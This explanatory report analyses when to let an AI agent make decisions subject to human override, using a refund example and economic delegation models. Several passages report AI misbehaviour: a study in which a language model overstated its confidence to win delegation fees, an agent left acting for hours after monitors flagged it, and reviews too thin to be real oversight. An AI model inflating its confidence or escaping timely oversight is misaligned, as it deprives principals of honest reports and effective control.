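# Delegating decisions to an AI system that a human can overrule: when authorisation is worth its cost

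## What it means to authorise an AI agent that a human can overrule

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that takes actions as well as answering questions, such as sending messages, editing records, running code or moving money. Authorising an agent means giving it the power to make some decision and act on it without asking first. The organisation that grants this power can still let a person undo what the agent did. Economists studied when this arrangement is better than keeping the decision long before software could be trusted with decisions, but they had human subordinates in mind.

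The principal is the person or body that chooses whether to give the agent authority and bears the consequences. The agent is the AI system that would make the decision. The reviewer is the human who can override the agent by reversing or replacing its decision. One person may be both principal and reviewer, as when a programmer lets a coding agent work on her own files and checks the changes afterwards. In a larger organisation, the principal and the reviewer are usually different. For example, a retailer bears the cost of bad refunds, but the person who can reverse them is a supervisor who has other work to do.

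An AI agent's authority is its permission to act. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), which covers AI systems that produce images, charts and interfaces, points out that evidence may support an action without giving the system permission to take it. For supply chains, *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) distinguishes an agent's authority, which determines the decisions it may make, from its autonomy, which is how independently it makes them in practice. A refund agent could have authority over every claim below some limit and still consult staff about most of them.

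### The order of events

A retailer that uses an AI agent to handle refund claims for broken kettles and late parcels decides what the agent may do before it knows which claims will come in. It therefore cannot limit the agent's authority to the claims the agent will get right. When a claim arrives, the agent learns something about it from the order history, the customer's photographs and the courier's tracking data, then pays, refuses or offers part of the sum. A human reviewer may then check the decision and can reverse it. Unless the reviewer does so, the decision stands, whether or not anyone checked it.

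Most of this sequence comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which underlies much of the later economics of delegation. In its model, a contract first gives either the boss or the subordinate the right to decide. Both then gather information privately, and the one without the right reports as much as he or she chooses to the other, who picks a project. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) uses nearly the same order for a human worker and an AI system that share a task. In both basic models, the choice is the last stage. A power to override adds a stage after it, where most of the difficulties lie.

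The grant of authority is often vaguer than a contract. An instruction to "sort out this customer's complaint" leaves open whether the agent may pay anything. *DelegationBench* (2026) measures how language models handle such instructions. The model receives a user's instruction, some context and a proposed action, and must choose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for missing facts or refuse. The test separates missing permission from missing information, since an agent can know everything about a claim and still have no right to settle it.

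### Four arrangements for one refund claim

The retailer can choose how much of the decision to give the agent. The table shows what happens to a single claim under each of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the agent does | Who must act before money moves | What happens if no human looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Gives an assessment, which staff may use or ignore | A member of staff, who makes the decision | The claim stays open |
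| Prior approval | Drafts a complete settlement and waits | The reviewer, who must approve the draft | The claim stays open |
| Reversible authority | Settles the claim at once | Nobody | The settlement stands, though the reviewer could have reversed it |
| Final authority | Settles the claim at once | Nobody | The settlement stands, and nobody had the power to reverse it |

The retailer has authorised the agent only under reversible authority and final authority. Under advice and prior approval, a human must still decide before the retailer commits any money, though prior approval only requires the human to say yes or no to a decision the agent has already worked out.

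Prior approval and reversible authority both involve an agent, a reviewer and a human with the last word. Under prior approval, a decision takes effect only if the human approves it, whereas under reversible authority it stands unless the human overrules it. Suppose the retailer gets 1,000 claims a day and the reviewer has time to read 50 (illustrative figures, not published ones). Under prior approval, the other 950 customers wait. Under reversible authority, the agent has already decided their claims, but any mistakes go uncorrected. The retailer's choice depends partly on whether it can better tolerate delays or uncorrected mistakes.

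A reviewer with a backlog of 950 drafts can clear it by approving them without reading. Prior approval then lets through exactly the same settlements as reversible authority would, only later and with a human name on each. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) calls such a checkpoint ceremonial. On its account, approval is meaningful only if the reviewer can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation. Otherwise, others may hold the reviewer responsible for outcomes he or she could not control.

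Reversible authority has a different weakness, which is that the decision takes effect before anyone can object. Stopping a draft takes the reviewer little more than the time to read it, while reversing a payment means writing to a customer and asking for the money back. Aghion and Tirole call this case "contingent delegation" and treat it in a short extension. The subordinate needs no prior approval, but the boss can step in later at a cost. In their example, the boss's best project is worth either a small or a large amount, and the cost of reversal lies between the two. A boss who discovers that the subordinate chose badly therefore overrules him only when the large amount is at stake. This means the arrangement involves tolerating some known mistakes, even without a policy of deference.

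Some acts cannot be undone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives the examples of a financial trade, a deleted database and an email to an outside party. An agent with permission to do such things has final authority over them, even if the policy document says otherwise. Reversal also requires a record of what the agent did and on whose behalf, and a way to contest it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on such mechanisms and concluded that few documented deployments reliably trace each consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and leave it open to challenge.

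An AI agent can remain able to act even after a person promptly starts reviewing its behaviour. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes an incident that the AI company OpenAI disclosed. A monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but the agent could keep acting for another 2.5 hours, until the run ended.

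### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. Shareholders have formal authority over a board they barely influence, and the board may approve whatever the executives send it. Formal and real authority can lie with different people because some are better informed than others.

In the model, the boss learns which project is best with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns it with probability *e*. Both probabilities rise with effort, which each would rather avoid. If the boss is informed, she picks the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate proposes. If she is uninformed and he is informed, she accepts his proposal, because choosing blindly would probably be worse. She therefore controls the decision with probability *E*, and he controls it with probability (1 − *E*)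 × *e*, although she always has the right to decide.

Applying this to the retailer's figures is still this report's own illustration, not a published result. If the reviewer finds the right answer in all 50 of the claims she reads, *E* is 0.05. If the agent finds the right answer 90% of the time, it controls 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, of the decisions, which is 855 claims a day compared with the reviewer's 50. In the remaining 95, neither finds the right answer, and in the model nothing happens. If the reviewer stops reading claims, *E* and her share of control both fall to zero, even though she still has the right to reverse any of the 1,000 settlements.

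Two assumptions behind this result are doubtful when the subordinate is an AI system. Aghion and Tirole assume that an uninformed subordinate admits ignorance and recommends doing nothing. Tomašev and colleagues point out that current AI models are prone to overconfidence even when they are wrong, so the agent may well confidently propose settlements for the 95 claims without any basis. Aghion and Tirole also assume that the subordinate's favourite project is worth something to the boss on average, which is why she does well to accept it unread. If the agent's proposals did harm on average, an uninformed reviewer would do better to refuse them all, and reversible authority would be a poor arrangement however diligent she was with her 50.

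Real authority tends to shift to the subordinate without anyone intending it. A boss with many subordinates has less attention for each. When delay reduces a project's value, she investigates only briefly, and if she trusts the subordinate enough she does not check at all. An AI agent that settles thousands of claims, each within seconds, creates both pressures. Keeping the agent in an advisory role may not prevent this. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. For example, if the retailer's assistant always offers a choice between a refund and a voucher, managers may not think of sending a new kettle.

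The number of times a reviewer overrides an agent is an imperfect measure of her real authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting overrides, but warn that subordinates censor themselves when they expect a refusal. A reviewer with no overrides in a month may have read nothing, or the agent may have come to avoid whatever she would reverse. She may also have read a good deal, disagreed with some of it and let it pass. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this forbearance from rubber-stamping, because a boss who holds back in small matters could still step in on a large one.

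### Where people face the choice now

Delegation to AI agents has gone furthest in software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file, which is the plainest form of prior approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company changed the default on several of its plans to a mode in which an automated classifier screens the agent's commands, replacing most of the permission prompts. Before the change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

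Experience seems to push people the same way. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which covers a study Anthropic published in February 2026, describes experienced users who let the agent work for long stretches without approving each step and interrupt it when something looks odd. It reports that they interrupt more often than novices do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, on the same study, plays down the increase. If The Decoder is closer to the truth, these users have stopped approving each step without doing much active review instead.

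Outside software, there is less evidence, and it consists more of designs than of results. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) presents a system of limited delegation designed for uses that include end-to-end processing of insurance claims, which is similar to the refund case. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which act on outside systems.

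The companies that build the most capable models must decide what to delegate to AI agents in their own research. Pistillo and colleagues find that people there still make the consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model, but infer from the companies' own disclosures that humans review less than 0.01% of what internal agents do. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50. These are inferences from voluntary and partial reports, and the Anthropic figures cover only its most-used internal platform. Reviewing such a small share does not prove that humans have lost control, since 50 well-chosen transcripts could reveal more than thousands picked at random. The reviewers' authority depends on how well the monitors select transcripts, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the summaries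 and human review that follow the flags.

### What the answer depends on

Whether the retailer should let its agent settle claims subject to override depends on the agent's preferences, the authorisation cost and the deference rule. An agent's preferences are the outcomes its choices tend towards. The distance between those outcomes and what the principal wants is called the bias, *b*, and the larger it is, the more the principal loses on each decision that stands without review. The authorisation cost, *k*, is the principal's cost per decision of letting the agent decide rather than keeping the decision, and it includes more than the price of the software. The deference rule sets when a reviewer lets a decision stand, and it can range from replacing every decision the reviewer disagrees with to reversing only clear breaches of policy.

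## The basic condition: when authorisation beats keeping the decision

A small numerical example, worked out for this report and not previously published, shows how the bias, the authorisation cost and the deference rule combine. It uses a standard set-up from the economics of communication, which Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) call the uniform–quadratic case in *Noisy talk*.

Suppose the retailer must decide what share of the purchase price to refund on each claim. The right share, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0, for a customer with no case, to 1, for a kettle that arrived broken. The retailer may pay any amount, including more than the price. Its loss is the squared difference between the share it pays and θ, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The agent knows θ but prefers to pay θ + *b*. If *b* is 0.3, the agent refunds half the price when θ is 0.2. When θ is 0.9,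 it refunds the full price and adds a voucher worth another 20% of the price.

A principal who keeps the decision knows only that θ is 1/2 on average. Her best choice is to refund half of every claim, because the average minimises the expected squared distance from θ. Her loss is zero when θ is 1/2 and 0.25 when θ is 0 or 1. Over all claims it averages 1/12, or about 0.0833, so authorisation is better only if its average loss is lower.

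### The inequality

Under final authority, the agent pays θ + *b* every time. Every decision is wrong by exactly *b*, so the loss is *b*².

Under reversible authority, the loss also depends on the reviewer. Suppose she finds out the right share with probability *q*, the detection rate, and practises fresh review, which means that she substitutes her own view whenever she has one. If she finds θ, she pays θ and the loss is zero. If she finds nothing, the agent's decision stands and the loss is *b*². The average loss is therefore (1 − *q*)*b*². The agent has no reason to moderate its choice, because that choice only matters when the reviewer finds nothing. (A reviewer with some tolerance, who left small known errors in place, would give it a reason.)

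The principal should authorise the agent if this loss plus the authorisation cost is below the loss from keeping the decision:

(1 − *q*)*b*² + *k* < 1/12

Setting *q* to zero gives the condition for final authority. The table extends the same illustration by applying both versions of the condition to agents with different biases, for a reviewer who finds the right answer 49% of the time.

| Bias *b* | Loss under final authority | Authorise if *k* is below | Loss under fresh review (*q* = 0.49) | Authorise if *k* is below |
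|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0733 | 0.0051 | 0.0782 |
| 0.2 | 0.0400 | 0.0433 | 0.0204 | 0.0629 |
| 0.3 | 0.0900 | never | 0.0459 | 0.0374 |
| 0.4 | 0.1600 | never | 0.0816 | 0.0017 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | never | 0.1275 | never |

An agent with a bias of 0.3 should not have final authority even if authorisation is free, because the loss would be 0.09, compared with 0.0833 from keeping the decision. Under fresh review, the loss from authorising the same agent is only 0.0459, so authorisation is worthwhile at any cost below 0.0374. The cost is in the same units as the loss, so if refunding the full price to someone who deserved nothing does the retailer £40 of damage, 0.0374 is about £1.50 a claim.

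### What the power to override adds

The power to override is worth *qb*² per decision, where *b* is the agent's bias and *q* is the reviewer's detection rate. This is 0.0441 when *b* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.49. The value rises with bias because each error the reviewer catches is larger. If authorisation is free, giving the agent final authority is acceptable up to a bias of 0.289, and fresh review at this detection rate raises the limit to 0.404. Between those two values, the principal is better off authorising the agent only if the reviewer can overrule it.

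Authorisation can beat keeping the decision because the agent knows something the principal does not. At *b* = 0.3, the agent's loss is only 0.0067 greater than the loss from the principal's guess, so a reviewer who removes a small part of it can make authorisation the better choice. The reviewer needs a detection rate of 7.4% if authorisation costs nothing, and 30% if it costs 0.02. A retailer's reviewer who reads 50 claims in 1,000 detects at most 5%, which leaves a loss of 0.0855 and is too little even when authorisation costs nothing.

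Economists disagree about whether a principal should keep a veto. Dessein (2002) found that keeping one typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* finds that, in its model, a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it deters the agent from carrying out poor projects and such projects are likely enough. Neither result carries over directly to fresh review. A veto replaces the agent's choice with a fixed default. The principal can use it without knowing the right answer, so the agent may tailor its choice to avoid a veto. Under fresh review, the reviewer acts only on an answer she has found, whatever the agent chose.

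The gain from override depends on the assumption that the reviewer's knowledge is available only if the principal authorises the agent. Suppose the same person could find θ 49% of the time while the retailer kept the decision, and would refund half the price otherwise. The loss from keeping the decision would then be 0.51 × 1/12, or 0.0425, which is less than the 0.0459 lost by authorising the agent. The condition for authorisation becomes *b*² + *k*/(1 − *q*) < 1/12, which an agent with a bias of 0.3 fails at any detection rate because its *b*² is 0.09.

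Aghion and Tirole model this second situation. Their boss also investigates, so the subordinate controls the decision only when he is informed and she is not, which happens in a fraction (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases. If her best project earns her *B* and his earns her a fraction α of that on average, he adds (1 − *E*) × *e* × α*B* to her expected payoff.

Which version of the condition applies to the retailer depends on where the reviewer's knowledge comes from. The original condition holds if she can find the right share only by checking the photographs and tracking data that the agent gathers while settling a claim, and staff who decide alone don't have that evidence. If the retailer can get the evidence and still keep the decision, it needs another reason to authorise a strongly biased agent, such as saving staff time.

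### How the condition moves

The loss depends on the square of the bias, so halving *b* from 0.3 to 0.15 cuts the loss under fresh review from 0.0459 to 0.0115. Each extra percentage point of detection saves the same amount for a given bias, and saves more when the agent is more biased. Ten more points save 0.009 per decision at *b* = 0.3 but only 0.001 at *b* = 0.1, so a retailer with a nearly unbiased agent gains little from better review. Any reduction in the authorisation cost *k* counts in full, so lowering *k* by 0.01 is worth slightly more than those ten points even at *b* = 0.3.

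The right-hand side of the inequality is the variance of θ given what the principal knows, which is 1/12 when θ could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose that staff can tell from the claim form whether the right refund is above or below half the price. They would then refund a quarter or three quarters of the price, and their loss would fall to 1/48, or 0.0208. The highest acceptable bias would fall from 0.404 to 0.202, so the agent with a bias of 0.3 would no longer be worth authorising under fresh review, even though neither the agent nor the reviewer has changed.

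Dessein reached a similar condition for a principal who can either delegate to a better-informed agent or ask it for information. She should delegate as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) summarises work by the economist Bengt Holmström on a principal who limits the agent to a set of permitted decisions. Holmström found that the agent should have more discretion the closer its preferences are to the principal's.

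These regularities do not always hold. In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2009) assumed that the right decision can take only a limited number of values, as when a claim calls for a refund, a replacement or nothing. They showed that for intermediate biases a slightly better-aligned agent need not get more discretion, and that a more uncertain principal need not grant more. Their results converge on Holmström's as the number of possible values grows. So for a retailer with a few fixed remedies, small improvements in alignment may be a poor guide to how much authority to add.

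Adding costs also complicates the choice. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe a model in which the principal bears a fixed cost for delegating, much like *k*, and a further cost for each option she inspects. The agent may misreport if inspection is unlikely. Finding the best rule in that model is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. However, simpler rules come within a constant factor of the best one when the cost of delegation is high or low.

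### Why an uninformed reviewer must let the decision stand

In the example, a reviewer who finds nothing lets the agent's decision stand, though she knows it is too generous by exactly *b*. She could apparently do better by subtracting the bias. If the agent pays 0.8 and *b* is 0.3, the right share must be 0.5, so she could pay that and lose nothing.

This works only if the agent does not adapt. An agent that anticipates the correction will pay θ + 0.6, so that subtracting 0.3 leaves the θ + 0.3 it wanted. The reviewer must then subtract 0.6, the agent adds more, and the process has no natural end. Once the reviewer may rewrite any decision, the agent's choice is only a message about θ. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2012) show formally in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* that if the principal cannot promise to leave the agent's choice alone, the result is the same whether the agent picks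 a decision or sends a message.

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the founding model of what economists call cheap talk, examines how much such a message can convey. A sender who knows θ sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both. The message itself has no direct effect on either of them and commits neither to anything. The receiver knows the sender's bias and allows for it. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the sender reveals only which of several intervals θ lies in. The receiver learns more when their preferences are closer.

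Blume and colleagues show that with a bias of 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two intervals. The sender reports whether θ is below or above 0.3, and the receiver chooses the middle of the reported interval, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender who sees θ = 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two choices, so it has no preference between the reports. It prefers 0.15 at any lower θ and 0.65 at any higher θ, so the reports are credible. A finer report would not be credible, because the sender would exaggerate. The receiver's loss is 0.0308, about three times the 0.01 she would lose by giving the agent final authority.

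The boundary between the two intervals lies at 1/2 − 2*b*, which reaches zero when *b* is 1/4. At or above that value, the message conveys no information. At *b* = 0.3, the receiver guesses 1/2 and has a loss of 1/12, the same as she would without the agent.

A promise to leave unchecked decisions alone is therefore valuable when the bias is small. At *b* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.49, the loss from fresh review is 0.0051 with the promise and 0.0157 without it. The loss is higher without the promise because the reviewer then has to rely on the two-interval message alone whenever she finds nothing. At *b* = 0.3 the promise itself is slightly harmful, since a reviewer free to refund half the price whenever she found nothing would reduce the loss to 0.0425. The case for the promise is then practical, because a retailer that has already paid a customer needs a better reason to ask for the money back than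 that it usually pays too much.

The comparison is less favourable to a free reviewer if her own information is partial. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) gave the receiver an imperfect signal of her own and found that this may make the sender's message less informative, so the receiver may lose part of what she gains from her own signal. Technical changes to the message can help, but the gain may be small. Blume and colleagues found that, at a bias of 0.1, a 1 in 126 chance of a message going astray lowers the loss from 0.0308 to 0.0300. The possibility of error makes the receiver respond to low reports with somewhat higher actions, which are closer to what the sender wants.

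Language models can also send distorted messages when they gain from delegation. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) studied an agent that reports its confidence before a user decides whether to delegate a task to it, and earns a fee if she does. The user should delegate only if the chance of success exceeds 1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*, where *e* is the effort of doing the task herself, *c* is the fee and *r* is the value of success. If the effort is 4, the fee 1 and the value 10, the threshold is 70%. The researchers told a language model its true chance of success, to rule out honest mistakes, and it still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail.

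The calculated loss from this behaviour was 68% of the gains from delegation in a two-period version of the game. Of that loss, 71% came from information that the reports no longer carried, which a user could not recover however well she understood the agent's incentives. The game is stylised and its payoffs reward exaggeration directly, but the result is evidence against relying on a reviewer to correct for a known bias.

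A principal who cannot promise to leave decisions alone may still be able to rule some out in advance. Kolotilin and colleagues describe business software that an organisation configures so that its managers cannot make certain trades. They prove that ruling out decisions can improve on cheap talk, because the principal has less room to exploit what the agent tells her. In the running example with *b* = 0.3, suppose the only possible refunds are 0.34 and 0.66. The agent recommends the lower one when θ is below 0.2 and the higher one otherwise, and the principal does best to follow either recommendation. Her loss is 0.0577, compared with 0.0833 when she could pay any amount.

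### Limits, errors and uncertain bias

Final authority fails at *b* = 0.3 partly because the agent may choose any refund. If the retailer forbids refunds above 0.7 of the price, the agent pays θ + 0.3 when θ is below 0.4 and exactly 0.7 otherwise. The cap stops the agent from overpaying on the strongest claims, though it now underpays some of them, and the loss falls from 0.09 to 0.054. Authorising the agent without a reviewer is then worthwhile if it costs less than 0.0293. Adding fresh review would reduce the loss to 0.0275.

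The example also assumes that the agent knows θ exactly. If it makes random errors, their variance adds to *b*². Errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 raise the loss under fresh review from 0.0459 to 0.051. A more accurate agent is always better in this example, but *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) identifies cases in which delegating to a better-informed agent leaves the principal worse off. If she chooses well between delegating and deciding herself, better information never leaves her worse off, since she can always keep the decision. Mistakes by the reviewer, or harm that reversal cannot undo, would also raise the loss under fresh review.

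The classic models assume that the principal knows *b*, and this is the assumption that fits AI systems least well. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) criticises the models for this and treats both the agent's values and its accuracy as uncertain. It finds that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision only to an agent with near-perfect alignment, but that delegating a particular kind of decision can be worthwhile despite significant misalignment if the agent is accurate enough. The inequality above tests whether to delegate a particular kind of decision, so an agent that passes it for refunds may still fail it for setting prices.

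Uncertainty about the bias makes authorisation less attractive even when the average bias stays the same, because larger biases cause disproportionately larger losses. If *b* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, the expected loss under fresh review is 0.051, compared with 0.0459 for a known bias of 0.3, and the highest worthwhile cost falls from 0.0374 to 0.0323. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) shows that if a principal knows only the upper limit of the bias, a rule set for that limit also protects her against every smaller bias. Here, that protection greatly lowers the highest worthwhile cost. If the retailer knows only that *b* is at most 0.4 and prepares for the worst, it should authorise the agent only if *k* is below 0.0017.

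## The agent's preferences: how far its aims may differ from the principal's

How much bias a principal should accept in an agent depends on her alternative to authorising it. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Dessein finds that delegating is better than asking for advice unless the agent's bias is large relative to the principal's uncertainty, because an agent that only advises has a reason to exaggerate.

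### Authority or advice

The table applies this comparison to the refund example. It is an illustration worked out for this report, not a published result. It assumes advice is as informative as Crawford and Sobel's model allows. The last column is for an agent that may pay any refund up to the best possible cap.

| Bias *b* | Loss with advice | Loss under final authority | Loss under final authority with a cap |
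|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.4 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |

Reducing the agent's bias from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the retailer's loss by a factor of 100 if the agent has final authority, but by a factor of only about nine if the agent just advises. Even at 0.01, the agent can credibly tell the retailer only which of seven ranges the right refund lies in. Advice does better than final authority only at biases above 0.289, where the advice no longer conveys any information.

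Giving an agent final authority, rather than only asking its advice, can add more value when its aims are further from the principal's. The gain is 0.0032 at a bias of 0.01, but 0.0208 at a bias of 0.1 or 0.2. If authorising an agent costs 0.01 more than asking it, the retailer should authorise an agent with a bias of 0.1 but only consult one with a bias of 0.01, whose reports are already nearly as useful as its decisions.

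Bengt Holmström's 1978 dissertation and his later *On The Theory of Delegation* founded this literature. In his model, the principal cannot tie the agent's pay to results and can only choose which decisions to permit. This suits an AI agent, which has no salary. As Hajiaghayi and Shin summarise it, he worked out when the best set of permitted decisions is a single unbroken range. In the refund example, that range has only an upper limit, equal to 1 − *b*. An agent with a bias of 0.1 may therefore pay up to 90% of the price, and one with a bias of 0.4 up to 60%. If authorisation costs nothing, the retailer does better by delegating within this limit than by keeping the decision whenever the bias is below 0.5. At 0.5, the agent pays half the price on every claim, as the retailer would without it.

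Dessein also found cases in which the principal does best to give control to an intermediary. Suppose the agent with a bias of 0.3 advises a supervisor, who makes the decision. Her own bias is 0.15 because she has to deal with the angry customers. Her aims are closer to the agent's than the retailer's are, so the agent can credibly tell her whether the right refund is above or below 0.2, whereas it could credibly tell the retailer nothing. The retailer's loss, again worked out here as an illustration, is 0.0658. That is less than it would lose by guessing or by giving the agent final authority, though a cap would do better still.

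### Trusting an agent with every decision

These results assume one known kind of decision, a known bias and an agent that makes no mistakes. Herrmann and colleagues relax all three assumptions. They describe an agent by its accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its value alignment (how closely its objectives match the principal's) and its reach (which problems and options it has access to).

They start with an agent that shares the principal's values and faces the same decisions, so that only its beliefs are in doubt. The principal "values" such an agent if, for every possible decision, she expects its choice to be at least as good as any option she could pick herself. Their Theorem 3.2, which they take from Dorst and colleagues (2021), states that she values the agent if and only if she totally trusts it. Total trust means that if she learned that the agent expects some quantity *X* to be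 at least *t*, she would expect the same:

E(*X* | the agent's expectation of *X* ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*, for every *X* and every *t*

An agent can meet this standard without being certain which state of the world is true. In one example, there are two equally likely states. The agent gives the true state a probability of 80% when it is the first and 90% when it is the second. The principal must bet on a state, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. She expects to break even if she bets alone, but the agent bets correctly every time.

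Even an agent with exactly the same aims as its principal should not be trusted with every decision if it is overconfident. Suppose a refund agent is 99% sure that a claim is genuine, but the retailer knows that such claims are genuine only 90% of the time (invented figures). The agent is still accurate enough for most refunds. But if approving a claim gains £1 when it is genuine and loses £20 when it is not, the agent expects to gain 79p by approving it, while the retailer expects to lose £1.10. The retailer should keep that decision for itself.

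Theorem 3.4 also allows the agent's values to differ from the principal's. Suppose the principal learned exactly what the agent believes and wants. She values the agent if and only if, whenever this knowledge would make her strictly prefer one act to another, the agent strictly prefers it too. So if the agent considers one event more likely than another, she must come to consider it at least as likely. The theorem requires the agent to be certain of its own beliefs and values, and the set of possible acts to be rich enough that any two can be combined into a third, such as doing one if it rains and the other if it doesn't. Two further technical conditions deal with ties and guarantee that the principal prefers some outcome to another.

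The proof uses a single disagreement to construct a decision that the principal would rather make herself. Suppose that, knowing the agent's beliefs and values, she would choose act *a* but the agent would choose act *b*. Because the set of acts is rich, it includes two acts that match *a* and *b* respectively wherever the agent has those beliefs and values, and are identical to each other everywhere else. If these are the only options, the agent picks the one that matches *b*. Delegating therefore leaves the principal worse off where they disagree and no better off elsewhere.

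This is why Herrmann and colleagues conclude that delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment. The test is strict because an agent fails it by causing any loss, however small. If a refund agent with a bias of 0.01 could refund only 0.5 or 0.51 of the price, and the right share were 0.5, it would refund 0.51 and fail the test, although the loss would be just 0.0001. The theorem therefore gives little reason to keep refunds away from a slightly biased agent. It is more relevant to an agent with general permission to run a business, because an agent that can make more kinds of decision is more likely to disagree with the principal about one where the loss is large.

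### Delegating some decisions despite disagreement

Herrmann and colleagues use a bet on rain to show that a principal can disagree with an agent and still do well to let it decide. The bet costs *x* dollars and pays one dollar if it rains. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely and does not yet know *x*. The agent will settle on a probability of either 60% or 40%. The principal believes the agent is badly underconfident, so she thinks rain is certain if the agent settles on 60% and impossible if it settles on 40%.

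She should let the agent decide, whatever the price turns out to be. At a price between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent buys the bet only when it will rain, so she wins every bet it buys. It always buys at lower prices and never buys at higher ones, as she would have on her own. But she would disagree with some of its choices. If the price is 0.9 and the agent thinks rain is 60% likely, it declines a bet that she would know to be a sure gain of 10 cents.

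The disagreement in this example is only about probabilities, as Herrmann and colleagues state in the conference version of their paper. The agent and the principal want the same thing, so the example does not show that a principal can tolerate an agent with different values. It also leaves out the option of asking the agent for advice. Since the agent has no reason to mislead her, the principal could ask for its probability, correct for its underconfidence and buy the bet at 0.9 whenever rain was certain. Herrmann and colleagues compare delegation only with a principal who decides unaided, which makes delegation look better than it would if compared with Dessein's alternative of asking for advice.

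Two of their other examples do involve different values. In one, Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. She earns 2 on average by always opening it. Bob can look into another box first, which rules out one of the three amounts, but an open box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to him than to her. If Alice let Bob decide, she would earn an average of 1.92 across the cases that Herrmann and colleagues list. She would earn 2.33 if he had the same information and shared her values. His information therefore raises her average by 0.33, but his different values lower it by 0.42, so she should keep the decision.

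In the other example, the box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225. On her own, Alice would never open it and would earn nothing. Bob can again rule out one amount, but he weighs each gain or loss by its square root. Across the cases the paper lists, his choices earn Alice 22.9 on average, compared with 29.2 if he shared her values. She should let him decide despite the misalignment. Herrmann and colleagues still recommend delegation when she pays Bob a fixed fee of $50, but their own cases do not support this, because the fee is more than twice what his choices earn her.

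### How reach changes the decisions that arise

An agent may face different decisions than the principal would have. Herrmann and colleagues mention high-stakes automated negotiations, which a person might never enter, and sophisticated manipulation techniques, which a person might not have. The principal must then compare how well she would do on the problems she would face with how well the agent would do on its own.

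In an example that isolates this effect, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values but access to different boxes. Alice has three boxes, one worth 2 on average and the others worth nothing or less. Bob has the same three and two more, worth 2.5 and 5. If both open every box worth opening, Alice averages 0.67 per available box and Bob 1.9. Alice would therefore gain from delegating even if Bob kept up to 1.23 per box for himself. She could even gain from delegating to an agent that was trying to harm her, if its worst option for her was better than her own best one.

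Reach can also make delegation worse, as Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge. A retailer's refund agent with a bias of 0.3 pays 30% of the price to customers who deserve nothing. If customers learn this, more will send in worthless claims. The loss from the agent's bias stays at 0.09 per claim, but the retailer bears it more often. A trial on last year's claims would not reveal the problem, because the customers who sent them were dealing with staff.

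### Two limits of the model: expected utility and the missing reviewer

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties maximise expected utility, meaning that each attaches fixed values to outcomes and picks the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability. They accept that this rarely holds in practice, particularly for AI systems based on neural networks, whose preferences may be circular or vary with context. They defend the assumption as a benchmark for rational choice. They also argue that even a transparent and consistent agent must be almost perfectly aligned before a principal can trust it with everything, so an opaque one can only be harder to trust.

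That argument is reasonable for universal delegation, but it does not extend to limited delegation, where the average loss is what matters. The assumption is less important there because the average loss depends only on which options the agent chooses. The retailer can therefore estimate it from a sample of settled claims without deciding whether the agent has a utility function. However, the retailer does need the agent to keep choosing as it did in the sample.

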